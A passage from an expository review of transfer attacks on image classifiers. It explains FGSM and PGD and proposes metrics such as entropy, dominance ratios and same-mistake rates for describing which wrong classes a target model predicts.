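# Which classes image classifiers predict under transferred adversarial attacks

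## Transfer attacks on image classifiers

An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has changed slightly, usually too little for a person to notice, so that an image classifier assigns it to the wrong class. Attackers can compute such changes easily when they have access to the classifier. They can also often fool a classifier they have never inspected, because an image made to fool one classifier tends to fool others. Researchers call this property transferability, and an attack that relies on it is a transfer attack. The attacker creates the images using a source model (often called a "surrogate") and submits them to a target model (or "victim"). Researchers usually measure such an attack by how often the target model errs, which does not show which wrong classes it predicts.

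### From pixels to a class

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, scale every pixel intensity to lie between 0 and 1, so that a grey image of $h$ by $w$ pixels becomes a vector of $hw$ numbers. A colour image has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel and needs $3hw$. At 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, that comes to 150,528 numbers. The network passes them through its layers and ends with one raw score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_m$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

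$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{m} e^{z_j}}$$

The prediction, or top class, is the class with the largest probability, which is always the class with the largest logit. Suppose a classifier has only three classes, cat, dog and frog, and a photograph of a cat produces logits of 5, 3 and 1. Softmax converts these to probabilities of about 87% for cat, 12% for dog and just under 2% for frog. To change the prediction, an attacker has to make another logit larger than the cat logit, and the dog logit is closer to it than the frog logit is.

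Such a classifier has no output for "none of these", so it assigns every image, however strange, to one of its $m$ classes. Every error is therefore a prediction of some specific wrong class. Most experiments use MNIST (handwritten digits in ten classes), CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) or ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes). On ImageNet, a wrong prediction can be any of 999 classes.

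### How small the change must be

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, first described adversarial examples for deep networks. Given an image $x$ and a wrong label $l$, they searched for the smallest change $r$ that makes the classifier give $x + r$ the label $l$, while keeping all pixel values between 0 and 1. With this method they made AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, label a row of unrelated photographs "ostrich". Random noise was much less effective at causing errors on MNIST digits. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but a classifier still got 51% of them right, while adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

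"Small" needs a definition, and two are in common use. The L2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length of the change, and the L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value:

$$\|r\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i r_i^2}, \qquad \|r\|_\infty = \max_i |r_i|$$

Changing one greyscale pixel from black to white scores 1 on both L2 and L-infinity. Changing all 150,528 values of a colour image by 0.063 scores about 24 on L2 but only 0.063 on L-infinity. An L-infinity limit therefore restricts how much each value can change, but not how many values change. Most transfer studies use this kind of limit. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a review and benchmark of more than a hundred transfer attacks, sets it at 16/255, as is usual in the field. Ordinary image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a red value of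 120 could become anything from 104 to 136. Neither norm matches human perception exactly, as Carlini and Wagner acknowledge, and a change of 16 levels is much larger than the changes in the earliest demonstrations.

### One gradient step, then many

During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights of a network so as to lower a loss. For classifiers this is normally the cross-entropy, $L(f(x), y) = -\log p_y$, which is small when the model gives the true class $y$ a high probability. An attacker turns the procedure round, holding the weights fixed and adjusting the pixels so as to raise the loss. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each pixel value, the direction and rate at which the loss changes as that value goes up. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed keeping only the sign of each entry and moving every value by the full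 limit $\epsilon$ in that direction:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\big)$$

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Goodfellow and colleagues expected it to work because of a calculation about linear models, and argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for the calculation to apply to them too. If a score is a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values, and the weights have an average size of $m$, then changing every value by $\epsilon$, with signs that match the weights, shifts the score by $\epsilon m n$. The shift grows with the number of pixel values, but the L-infinity norm of the change stays at $\epsilon$. For example, if the weights had an average size of 0.01, changing each of 150,528 values by 0.007 with matching signs would move the score by more than 10, enough to overturn almost any prediction. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel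 out.

They are not exactly linear, however, and the gradient at the original image grows less reliable as the image moves away from it. The remedy is to take many small steps and recompute the gradient at each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard version of this, projected gradient descent or PGD, the centre of their work on robust training. With $x_k$ for the image after $k$ steps and $\alpha$ for the step size, the update is

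$$x_{k+1} = \Pi\Big(x_k + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x_k), y)\big)\Big)$$

The projection $\Pi$ returns the image to the permitted region. For an L-infinity limit, this means clipping each value. With a limit of 16/255, a red value that began at 120 and has reached 137 is set back to 136. In the Wang benchmark, $\alpha$ is 1.6/255 and an untargeted attack runs for ten steps, which is just enough for a value that moves in the same direction at every step to reach the limit.

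PGD often starts at a random point inside the permitted region. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starts for each of five images and found that the final losses were close together. In related tests, the end points were far apart. So a single image has many adversarial versions on a single source model, with about the same loss. The loss also doesn't determine which wrong class they reach, because $-\log p_y$ depends only on the probability of the true class, not on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes.

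### Untargeted and targeted attacks

The attack just described is untargeted: it succeeds if the model predicts anything other than $y$. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model predicts one particular wrong class, which the attacker has fixed beforehand. Call this the intended class, $c$. The attacker now lowers the loss for $c$ where before the aim was to raise the loss for $y$, and the update changes accordingly:

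$$x_{k+1} = \Pi\Big(x_k - \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x_k), c)\big)\Big)$$

The choice of target class $c$ affects how hard the task is. Carlini and Wagner drew it at random from the wrong classes for an average case. They also tried every wrong class, or a sample of 100 for ImageNet, and reported the easiest and the hardest. They regard untargeted attacks as strictly weaker than targeted ones, since anyone who can reach every wrong class can keep the result that needed the smallest change. Targeted attacks also take more computation, and Wang and colleagues give them 300 steps.

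### Attacking a model that the attacker cannot see

All these formulas need the gradient, and computing it requires the model's weights. An attacker has the target model's weights in the white-box setting but not in the black-box setting. In a pure transfer attack, which is a black-box attack, the attacker has only a source model, uses it to compute the images and then submits them to the target model. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) defines an untargeted attack as transferring when the image fools both models, even if they make different errors. A targeted attack transfers when both models predict the intended class.

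Adversarial images that consistently fool the source model may not fool other models. Wang and colleagues made adversarial images on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and tested them on other ImageNet models, including two more convolutional networks (VGG-16 and Inception-v3) and a vision transformer (ViT), which has a quite different internal design. They measured the percentage of images that each model misclassified.

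| Attack on ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 itself | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step (FGSM) | 49.2 | 54.6 | 32.8 | 11.9 |
| Ten steps | 99.6 | 36.5 | 17.7 | 7.5 |
| Ten steps with momentum | 99.9 | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 |
| Momentum and variance tuning | 99.6 | 70.8 | 57.3 | 31.9 |

Increasing the number of attack steps from one to ten doubles the error rate on ResNet-50 and lowers it on every other model in the table. The ten-step attack fits peculiarities of the source model that the others do not share. Momentum carries earlier gradients into each new step, and variance tuning also uses gradients at nearby images. Both make the perturbation less specific to one model. ViT still correctly classifies about two thirds of the images from the best attack in the table.

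In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) trained 36 models and found that perturbations transferred better from source models that had gone through adversarial training, a defence that adds adversarial examples to the training data.

### Levels of ignorance

In most experiments, the attacker still knows a lot about the target model. The best-informed black-box attacker has the target's training data and set of classes, and lacks only its architecture and weights. The Wang comparison uses this kind of attacker, since its standard models all share the ImageNet classes.

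An attacker who lacks the target's training images has to train the source model on other images of the same classes. To test this case, Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training set into halves of 30,000 digits and made adversarial examples on a small network trained on the first half. A network with a different layout, trained on the same half, got 26.2% of them wrong, and a network with the original layout, trained on the second half, got 5.9% wrong. Random noise of similar strength caused errors of between 2% and 3%. When they strengthened the perturbations by about 40% on average, the two figures rose to 98% and 43%. However, examples made on the network with the different layout fooled the original network only 6.25% of the time. Transfer in one direction is therefore a poor guide to transfer in the other, and these results don't establish that data matters more than architecture.

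Two halves of MNIST are also very similar data. A harder test gives the attacker images from a different source. *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (2023) collected one set of images through Bing and another through Google, then attacked models trained on one set using source models trained on the other. On cats versus dogs, attacks worked almost equally well in both directions. On men versus women, attacks from Bing-trained models on Google-trained ones worked better than the reverse.

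An attacker may not even know the target model's classes. Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap*, give the example of a hospital model that grades pain from facial expressions. An outsider could photograph faces but could hardly guess the hospital's grading scheme. The researchers trained pairs of models with the same architecture and varied how many classes and training images each pair shared. Attack success did not rise with overlap as expected, and the pattern differed between datasets. They suspected that ordinary PGD relies on "easy" wrong classes, such as a second breed of dog, which the target model may not have. Their modified attack hides random classes of the source model while computing the perturbation, so that it cannot depend on any single similar class.

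Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer*, achieved targeted transfer between classifiers whose label sets had no class in common. They built a table of correspondences between the two sets of classes, then steered images towards source classes that corresponded to the intended one. Classifiers with separate label sets cannot literally predict the same wrong class, so any comparison of their errors depends on a table of this sort.

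Researchers have done little work on these harder settings. In *SoK*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) sorted 164 black-box attacks by their assumptions about the attacker. They found none designed for an attacker with plenty of data that overlaps only partly, or not at all, with the target model's data, although they think this may be the most realistic case.

### Transfer without queries

Black-box attackers can sometimes also submit images to the target model and see its output. Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *BlackboxBench*, separate score-based attacks, which use the probabilities that the target model returns, from decision-based attacks, which use only the predicted class. Transfer attacks use neither, because they are made without querying the target model. Some methods combine querying with transfer. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against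 Machine Learning*, sent synthetic images to a classifier hosted by MetaMind, trained a source model on the labels it returned, and used that source model to make adversarial images. The MetaMind classifier misclassified 84.24% of them.

Whether the attacker can query the target model affects which class it predicts. An attacker with query access can see which wrong class the model is moving towards and adapt the image to it. Papernot and colleagues trained their source model to imitate the target model's decisions, which probably makes the two models more likely to agree. In a pure transfer attack, the attacker does not fit the image to the target model, so the predicted class depends on what the two models share and on the target model's own biases.

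### What a success rate leaves out

Nearly all the figures above are success rates. For $N$ adversarial images $x'_i$ with true classes $y_i$, Wang and colleagues compute

$$\text{success rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x'_i) \neq y_i\big]$$

where the bracket counts 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. Definitions vary a little. The fooling rate in the survey by Gu and colleagues counts only images that fooled the source model to begin with. If 80 images out of 100 fool the source model and 40 of those also fool the target model, which gets the rest right, the fooling rate is 50% and the success rate above is 40%. The survey also describes a finer measure, the rank of the true class after the attack, which shows how far that class has fallen but not what replaced it.

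If a target model misclassifies 600 of 1,000 adversarial images, the attack's success rate is 60% whether the errors are scattered over hundreds of classes or the model labels all 600 images as an ostrich. The difference matters to anyone who relies on the classifier, since a car that mistakes a stop sign for a yield sign will behave differently from one that mistakes it for a speed limit sign. Goodfellow and colleagues had already noticed in 2014 that models fooled by the same image often predict the same wrong class. The success rate doesn't show whether the target model's errors match the source model's wrong class, fall in classes that resemble the true one, or are mostly concentrated in a handful of classes.

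## How to measure the spread of predicted classes

A confusion matrix records which class the model predicts for each true class, while a success rate only measures how often the prediction is wrong. The matrix has one row for each true class and one column for each class the model can predict. After a transfer attack, the entry $n_{ij}$ is the number of images of true class $i$ that the target model assigns to class $j$. Correct predictions lie on the diagonal and count as failed attacks, as *Deceptive Diffusion* (2024) notes beside its own matrices. The success rate is the share of images off the diagonal.

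Wei, Liu and colleagues (2018) published a full matrix for 10,000 attacked MNIST digits in *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning*. They attacked the classifier directly, with a single FGSM step of size 0.2, so their matrix is not evidence about transfer, but a matrix from a transfer attack is read the same way. The table shows three of the matrix's ten rows as percentages. The table's last row covers all ten digits and is calculated from the full matrix and the number of images of each digit.

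| True digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.8 | 1.8 | 6.7 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 69.1 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 8.2 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 6.8 | 0.5 | 12.3 | 9.2 | 1.5 | 7.8 | 0.6 | 6.8 | 52.4 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 6.3 | 4.8 | 4.5 | 1.4 | 4.9 | 57.1 | 7.9 |
| All digits | 3.3 | 2.5 | 19.4 | 6.0 | 4.9 | 22.9 | 1.6 | 6.4 | 28.6 | 4.5 |

The rows for 0, 1 and 4 are per-class spreads, which give the share of one true class's images that the model assigns to each class. The bottom row is the overall spread, the same shares counted over all attacked images. With $n_i$ images of class $i$ and $N$ images in total, the two are

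$$q_{j|i} = \frac{n_{ij}}{n_i}, \qquad q_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i n_{ij}$$

The attack has nearly the same success rate on zeros (94%) and fours (95%), but the zeros mostly become fives and the fours mostly become eights. The pattern can also differ between experiments on the same digits. In *Understanding and Diagnosing Vulnerability under Adversarial Attacks* (2020), which also used an untargeted attack on MNIST, 53.5% of the misclassified fours became nines, compared with 7.9% of the fours in the matrix above.

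### Summarising the matrix

An ImageNet matrix has a million entries, too many to read as one would a matrix of 100, so it needs a summary. The simplest is the number of distinct classes that the model predicts. *Adversarial Attacks and Defense Methods for Power Quality Recognition* (2022), which studies electrical signals rather than images, uses a version of this. For each true class, it counts the wrong classes that receive at least one of that class's samples. A few stray images can raise this count a lot. In the matrix from Wei and colleagues, it is nine, the maximum, for every digit except 3, because no 3 was classified as a 6. The count is nine even for the zeros, more than two thirds of which were assigned to a single wrong class.

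The dominance ratio $D_k$ avoids this problem. *FG-UAP* (Ye, Cheng and Huang, 2022) defines it as the percentage of predictions that fall in the $k$ most frequently predicted classes. For the MNIST matrix, $D_1$ is 28.6% and $D_3$, which covers the digits 8, 5 and 2, is 70.9%. The ratio is easy to understand, but it depends on the choice of $k$ and ignores how the remaining predictions are distributed.

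Entropy uses all the shares at once:

$$H = -\sum_{j=1}^{m} q_j \log_2 q_j$$

A class with no predictions contributes zero. $H$ is 0 bits if every image lands in one class and reaches its maximum, $\log_2 m$, if all $m$ classes receive equal shares. Entropy is easier to interpret as an effective number of classes, $2^H$, which is the number of equally common classes that would have the same entropy. The overall spread of the MNIST matrix has an entropy of 2.76 bits, or 6.8 effective classes out of ten. This number is high even though the attack sends 71% of images to three digits, because the other seven digits raise the entropy. A dominance ratio is therefore worth reporting next to the effective number.

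These measures also apply to a single row of the matrix. The predictions for the zeros have an entropy of 1.72 bits, or 3.3 effective classes, and those for the fives have 2.77 bits, or 6.8 effective classes. Averaging the row entropies, weighted by the number of images in each row, gives a per-class entropy of 2.42 bits.

### Three attacks with the same success rate

Suppose a test set has ten classes with 100 images each, and three attacks each make the target model misclassify all 1,000 images.

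Under attack A, the model swaps classes in pairs, labeling every cat a dog and every dog a cat, and likewise for the other four pairs. Under attack B, it assigns 730 of the images to one class and 30 to each of the other nine. Under attack C, it spreads its errors for each class evenly over the nine wrong classes, with about 11 images in each.

| | A: pairs swap | B: one class dominates | C: errors fall evenly |
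|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Distinct classes predicted | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Dominance ratio $D_1$ | 10% | 73% | 10% |
| Overall entropy (bits) | 3.32 | 1.70 | 3.32 |
| Effective number of classes | 10 | 3.2 | 10 |
| Average per-class entropy (bits) | 0 | 1.46 | 3.17 |

For B, the overall entropy is $-0.73\log_2 0.73 - 9 \times 0.03\log_2 0.03$, or about $0.33 + 1.37 = 1.70$ bits. Its per-class figure also assumes that the images outside the dominant class scatter evenly. For C, each true class has nine possible wrong classes, so the per-class entropy is $\log_2 9 = 3.17$ bits.

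Only B is a collapse, meaning that one or a few classes receive most of the images overall. Within each true class, however, A is the most concentrated of the three. The model labels all 100 cats as dogs, for example, and anyone who knows an image's true class can name the wrong label with certainty. The overall spread under A is still flat, because every class loses 100 images and gains 100. It is equally flat under C and for a model that classifies every unattacked image correctly, so the overall spread alone would not reveal attack A.

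The overall entropy minus the average per-class entropy is the mutual information between true and predicted class, which measures how much knowing the true class narrows down the prediction. It is 3.32 bits for A, 0.24 for B and 0.15 for C, where knowing the true class rules out only that class. For the MNIST matrix, it is 0.34 bits. Most errors in that matrix go to the same few digits whatever the original digit was, so it is closer to B than to A, although its overall spread is much wider than B's.

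### Which images to count

Real attacks leave some predictions correct, which can make the errors look more spread out than they are. Suppose that the target model still labels half the images in each of ten classes correctly, labels the other half of every class except frogs as frogs, and labels the other half of the frogs as cats. Over all 1,000 images, $D_1$ is 50% and the effective number of classes is 5.9. Over the 500 errors alone, $D_1$ is 90% and the effective number is 1.4. The figures for all images describe what a user of the model would see during an attack. Comparisons between attacks of different strength should use the figures for errors, because a weak attack leaves many labels correct and would otherwise seem to scatter its errors.

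For a single true class, the effect has an exact form. If the attack succeeds on a share $s$ of the images, and the errors alone have entropy $H_{\text{wrong}}$, then the entropy over all images of that class is

$$H = -s\log_2 s - (1-s)\log_2(1-s) + s\,H_{\text{wrong}}$$

The first two terms come from the mixture of right and wrong predictions, and they are zero when the attack always fails or always succeeds. In the MNIST matrix, the predictions for misclassified zeros have an entropy of 1.48 bits, against 1.72 for all zeros. If an attack grew stronger without changing the distribution of these errors, the entropy over all zeros would rise to about 1.92 bits at a success rate of 74% and then fall to 1.48 at 100%. The fall could be mistaken for the errors becoming more concentrated. This may partly explain why, in *Identifying Classes Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* (2019), the entropy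 for two CIFAR-10 models first rose and then fell as the perturbation grew.

Perturbation size also changes the predicted class of individual images, so comparisons need to hold it fixed. Wei and colleagues show a handwritten 1 that their classifier labels 7 after a perturbation of size 0.1 and 8 after one of size 0.2. *Identifying Classes Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* shows an image of a frog that is labeled a deer at size 0.1 and a frog again at 0.2.

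Another choice is whether to include images that the target model got wrong before the attack. The benchmark by Wang and colleagues divides by all adversarial images. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) divides only by the images that the target detector had classified correctly, to separate failures caused by the attack from earlier errors. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) counts a success only if both the source model and the target model misclassify the image.

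Suppose a target model misclassifies 200 of 1,000 clean images, and after the attack it misclassifies those 200 and another 400. The success rate is 60% over all images and 50% over the 800 it originally classified correctly. A third of the errors in the confusion matrix then come from images that the model misclassified even without the attack, and their predicted classes may reflect its ordinary confusions more than the attack. Counting only the 800 images removes these errors. When comparing the wrong classes of the two models, it makes sense to count only images that the source model also misclassifies, but this excludes images that fool only the target model.

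### Unequal classes and clean images

Class sizes affect the overall spread even if the attack treats every class alike. Take a test set of 900 dogs and 100 cats, and an attack that swaps the two classes. The target model now labels 900 images as cats, so $D_1$ is 90% and the effective number of classes is 1.4, which looks like a collapse. To correct for this, one can average the per-class spreads with equal weight for each class:

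$$\bar q_j = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} q_{j|i}$$

Each class then has a share of 50%, and the effective number is 2. The correction makes little difference for MNIST, because the test set contains between 892 and 1,135 images of each digit. Equal weights change the share of the digit 8 from 28.6% to 28.4%.

A dominance ratio also needs a baseline. If predictions fall evenly over $m$ classes, $D_k$ is $k/m$, so $D_1$ is 0.1% for the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Ye and colleagues compare their ratios with this figure, and those measured under attack are hundreds of times higher. An even baseline is too crude for smaller effects, because a classifier may predict some classes too often on clean images. If a model labels 14% of clean images and 16% of attacked images as frogs in a balanced ten-class test, its existing bias accounts for four percentage points of the excess over 10%, and the attack for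 two. The power-quality study prints confusion matrices for clean signals and for its three attacks, so readers can make this kind of comparison for every pair of classes.

### Few images and many classes

Much of the transfer literature, including the Wang benchmark and *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues), uses a set of 1,000 ImageNet-compatible images. A set that size is large enough to estimate a success rate to within about three percentage points, but too small to estimate how predictions spread over 1,000 classes.

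If a target model picks a class uniformly at random for each of the 1,000 images, its true spread is flat, with 1,000 effective classes. But some classes will come up several times by chance and others not at all, so the sample will contain only about 632 distinct classes. The measured entropy will be about 9.1 bits instead of 9.97, which gives an effective number of about 560. The most common class will typically receive five or six images, so $D_1$ will be five or six times the flat baseline even though the predictions haven't collapsed.

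If an attack sent half the images to one class, the collapse would still be obvious in a sample of 1,000 images. Moderate differences in the effective number of classes would be hard to interpret unless both measurements used the same number of images. The predictions for the clean versions of the same 1,000 images are also a useful comparison, because they have similar sampling error.

So few images are not enough to measure the spread for each class. With about one image per class, each row of the matrix has a single entry and an entropy of zero, so the result would look like attack A whatever the target model did. Ye and colleagues use the full ImageNet validation set of 50,000 images, or 50 per class. Even then, the effective number for one true class cannot exceed 50, although there are 999 wrong classes. Merging the 1,000 classes into broader groups, such as dogs, birds and vehicles,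 gives more reliable figures but loses detail.

### Labels or probabilities

The measures so far use only the top class for each image. Some studies instead report an entropy based on the model's probabilities, which can be very different. Wei and colleagues compute the entropy of the ten probabilities for each image, then average it over the images of one digit. For attacked zeros, the average is 2.97 bits, close to the maximum of 3.32. The predicted labels of the same zeros have an entropy of only 1.72 bits, because the model labels 69% of them as fives even though it is unsure about each image.

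The average entropy per image can differ widely from the entropy of the predicted labels. If a model gives every image a probability of 19% for frog and 9% for each of nine other classes, the average entropy per image is 3.27 bits, but the entropy of the labels is zero because every label is frog. A model that is completely certain about each image has an average entropy of zero, even if its labels are spread evenly over all ten classes.

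One can also average the probabilities over all images and compute the entropy of the average. This measures the spread over classes and accounts for near misses. In the frog example, however, it again gives 3.27 bits, even though every prediction is the same. The averaged probabilities also change with the softmax temperature, which rescales the logits without changing the top class. Top-class labels are a more direct measure of which wrong class the target model predicts.

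### What evaluations report

In their review of black-box attacks, Suya and colleagues wrote that evaluations "typically rely solely on attack success rates", plus the number of queries for attacks that use them, and so ignore how success varies between images and between tasks. They also found that many comparisons use settings so easy that nearly every attack approaches 100% success, which makes the attacks hard to rank. They recommended harder settings, such as targeted attacks, smaller perturbations and adversarially trained target models, and comparing attacks at equal running time instead of equal numbers of steps. These changes would make success rates more informative, but for untargeted attacks the rates would still only count errors, without recording which classes were predicted.

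Wei and colleagues had already argued in 2018 that the success rate was not enough, and added a success rate for each true class as well as the entropies and the matrix. Zhang and colleagues object that the usual rate shows only whether the true class, or the intended class in a targeted attack, ranks first, so they record that class's rank instead. With small steps, the true class fell on average only to about rank 15 of 1,000 on the target model, so many successful attacks leave the true class near the top.

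Later surveys have kept to success rates. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) describes evaluating transferability by success rates between architectures, tasks and datasets. The 2026 review by Wang and colleagues lists issues that evaluations neglect, including the choice of model weights, the rounding of pixel values when images are saved, and the amount of computation required, but the list does not include the predicted classes.

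*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), a study of medical imaging models, found that success rates correlate only weakly with image quality and perturbation size, and concluded that a single metric is not enough. The other metrics it reports alongside success rate describe the altered image rather than the model's prediction.

Reporting the classes would take little extra work, because a program already needs the target model's predicted class for each image to count errors. For a test of 1,000 images, a file of 1,000 lines would be enough. Each line would give the true class, the target model's predictions before and after the attack, and the source model's prediction for the attacked image.

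## Whether the target model repeats the source model's mistake

Suppose an attacked photograph of a cat makes the source model predict "dog". The target model may still predict "cat", make the same mistake by predicting "dog", or make a different mistake, such as predicting "frog". A target model that mostly makes the same mistakes will tend to reproduce the source model's overall spread of predicted classes, including any collapse onto a few classes. Many transfer studies never examine the predicted classes, as *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021) points out, and the studies that examine them use conflicting terms. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) calls transferability targeted whenever both models predict the same wrong class, while most studies use the term only for a class that the attacker chose beforehand.

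### Five ImageNet models

In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-Box Attacks* (2016), Liu, Chen and colleagues tested transfer between five ImageNet classifiers: VGG-16, GoogLeNet and three ResNets of different depths. They used 100 images that all five models classified correctly, so the attack caused every later error. Their main attack changed the pixel values by a root mean square of about 23 levels out of 255, which is strong by current standards because the usual L-infinity limit of 16 levels also caps the root mean square at 16.

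All the untargeted images from this attack fooled the source model. On the other four models, accuracy fell to between 5% and 39%, depending on the source and target models. Gaussian noise of about the same strength left accuracy between 67% and 86%, so the size of the change doesn't explain the errors. Much smaller adversarial changes, with a root mean square below 2, still fooled the source model every time, but the other models classified 84% to 100% of those images correctly.

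In an appendix, Liu and colleagues compare the wrong classes that models predict for adversarial images made using VGG-16. The number of shared mistakes in the table is calculated from the percentages they report.

| Images made on VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-152 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors out of 100 | 83 | 83 | 78 | 95 |
| Same mistake as VGG-16 | 19 | 15 | 15 | 16 |
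| Same mistakes as a share of errors | 22.9% | 18.1% | 19.2% | 16.8% |

Liu and colleagues call this the "same mistake effect" and give its range as 12% to 40%. That range covers every pair among the five models, including pairs of target models. The 40% is the agreement between two target models, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. Agreement with the source model, VGG-16, is only 17% to 23%, so about four in five errors were different from the source model's. Two faster one-step attacks gave similar figures (15% to 23%).

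Even so, 17% is far above chance. A target model that picked evenly among the 999 wrong classes would match VGG-16 on 0.1% of its errors, but chance agreement is higher than that because the models favour some of the same classes. VGG-16 labeled 15% of the images as jigsaw puzzles, and ResNet-50 labeled 12% that way. Two models that chose independently in these proportions would agree on 1.8% of images through jigsaw puzzles alone, and the other common classes would bring the total to between 2% and 4%. The observed 22.9% is still several times higher, so the two models must be responding to something in the individual images.

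The 40% agreement between the two ResNets implies that they gave the same wrong class to at least 28 images. ResNet-101 agreed with VGG-16 on only 15, so on at least 13 images both ResNets predicted the same wrong class and VGG-16 predicted a different one, so target models can share a mistake that the source model did not make.

### Agreement on digits, and a linear explanation

Goodfellow and colleagues had found much higher agreement on MNIST. They made adversarial digits on a maxout network, a type of deep network, and tested two shallow models on them. One was a softmax regression, a linear classifier, and the other was a radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds strongly only to inputs near patterns it has learned. Of the digits that fooled the maxout network, the softmax model gave 54.6% the same wrong class and the RBF network 16.0%. Most of the gap comes from the models'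 different error rates. Among digits that both the maxout network and the shallow model misclassified, agreement was 84.6% for the softmax model and 54.3% for the RBF network.

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that neural networks trained on the same task resemble the linear classifier for that task. A perturbation that pushes one network towards a class would then push the others towards the same class. They did not claim that this accounts for every shared mistake.

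On ImageNet, Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of different models are nearly at right angles, with average cosines of 0.01 to 0.04, and concluded that the linear explanation fails there. That conclusion may be too strong. With 150,528 pixel values, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.003 in size and is as often negative as positive. An average of 0.02 is therefore small but probably not accidental, and even a weak common direction could let a large perturbation transfer. The low cosines do rule out the simple version of the explanation, in which the models have nearly the same gradient.

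### Targeted attacks from a single source

Liu and colleagues found that an attacker who chooses the source model's wrong class can rarely make the target model predict it, even though the models agree on a fifth of their untargeted errors. They picked the intended classes by hand to be far from the true ones. The source model predicted the intended class for every image, but the other models did so for only 0% to 4% of them. Stronger perturbations raised the maximum to 5%. When images perturbed to fool VGG-16 were given to ResNet-50, the two models made the same mistake on 19 of 100 images under the untargeted attack and 2 under the targeted attack. An untargeted attack can end in whichever class is easiest to reach, and that class is more likely than a hand-picked one to be easy to reach on the target model too.

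Attacking four models at once was more successful. A fifth model, not used to make the images, predicted the intended class for 11% to 46% of them. The researchers also submitted targeted images to Clarifai, a commercial service with its own set of labels. They judged its labels to be close to the intended class for 2% of the images made on VGG-16 and 18% of those made on an ensemble.

Some later attacks using a single source model have far exceeded the near-zero rates. A ten-step attack in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) gave similarly poor results, but Gu and colleagues describe a 2021 study which found that such tests stopped too early. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) reports attacks that directly increase the logit of the intended class. After 300 steps, their success ranged from about 1% for one pair of models to 72% for another. The number of steps alone doesn't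 explain the improvement, because the best pair had already reached 64% after 100 steps, as many as Liu and colleagues used. The later attack also used momentum and varied the input image at each step. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) found another large improvement from using a slightly robust source model. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) still treats targeted transfer as the harder problem, partly because the gradient of the usual loss fades as the attack proceeds.

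### Decision regions around one image

Liu and colleagues also plotted the classes that each model predicts around a single photograph of an anemone fish. They moved the image in two directions, along the gradient of VGG-16 and along a random direction at right angles to it, and coloured each point of the resulting plane by its predicted class. The number of distinct labels in the plane was small for every model:

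| VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-152 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 21 | 10 | 21 |

At most 21 of the 1,000 classes can be reached in this plane, which helps to explain why a one-step attack almost never hits an intended class. Each photograph could have its own small set of classes around it, leaving predictions widely spread overall, so this limit is not evidence that they collapse onto a few classes.

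The models agree most near the original image. The boundaries of their "anemone fish" regions lie close together, and "orange" is the first class that all three ResNets switch to along the VGG-16 gradient. Further out, the predicted classes differ between models, even among the ResNets. Another plot uses a direction computed by a targeted attack on four models. The regions for the intended class nearly coincide in those four, while the remaining model, ResNet-101, has a much smaller region with almost the same centre.

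These plots suggest how a target model can err without repeating the source model's mistake. The model errs when an image crosses the boundary around its true class, and the boundaries between the wrong classes then determine which one the model predicts. Models can have similar boundaries of one kind and different boundaries of the other. However, the plots all come from one photograph, and plots for another could look different.

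### Counting same and different mistakes

Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021), in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, made the distinction between same and different mistakes the subject of a whole study. For a source model $S$ and a target model $T$, they count only images $x$ of true class $y$ that both models classify correctly and whose attacked version $x'$ fools $S$. Over these images, they define three ratios:

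$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{unfooled} &= P\big[T(x') = y\big] \\
\text{same mistake} &= P\big[T(x') = S(x')\big] \\
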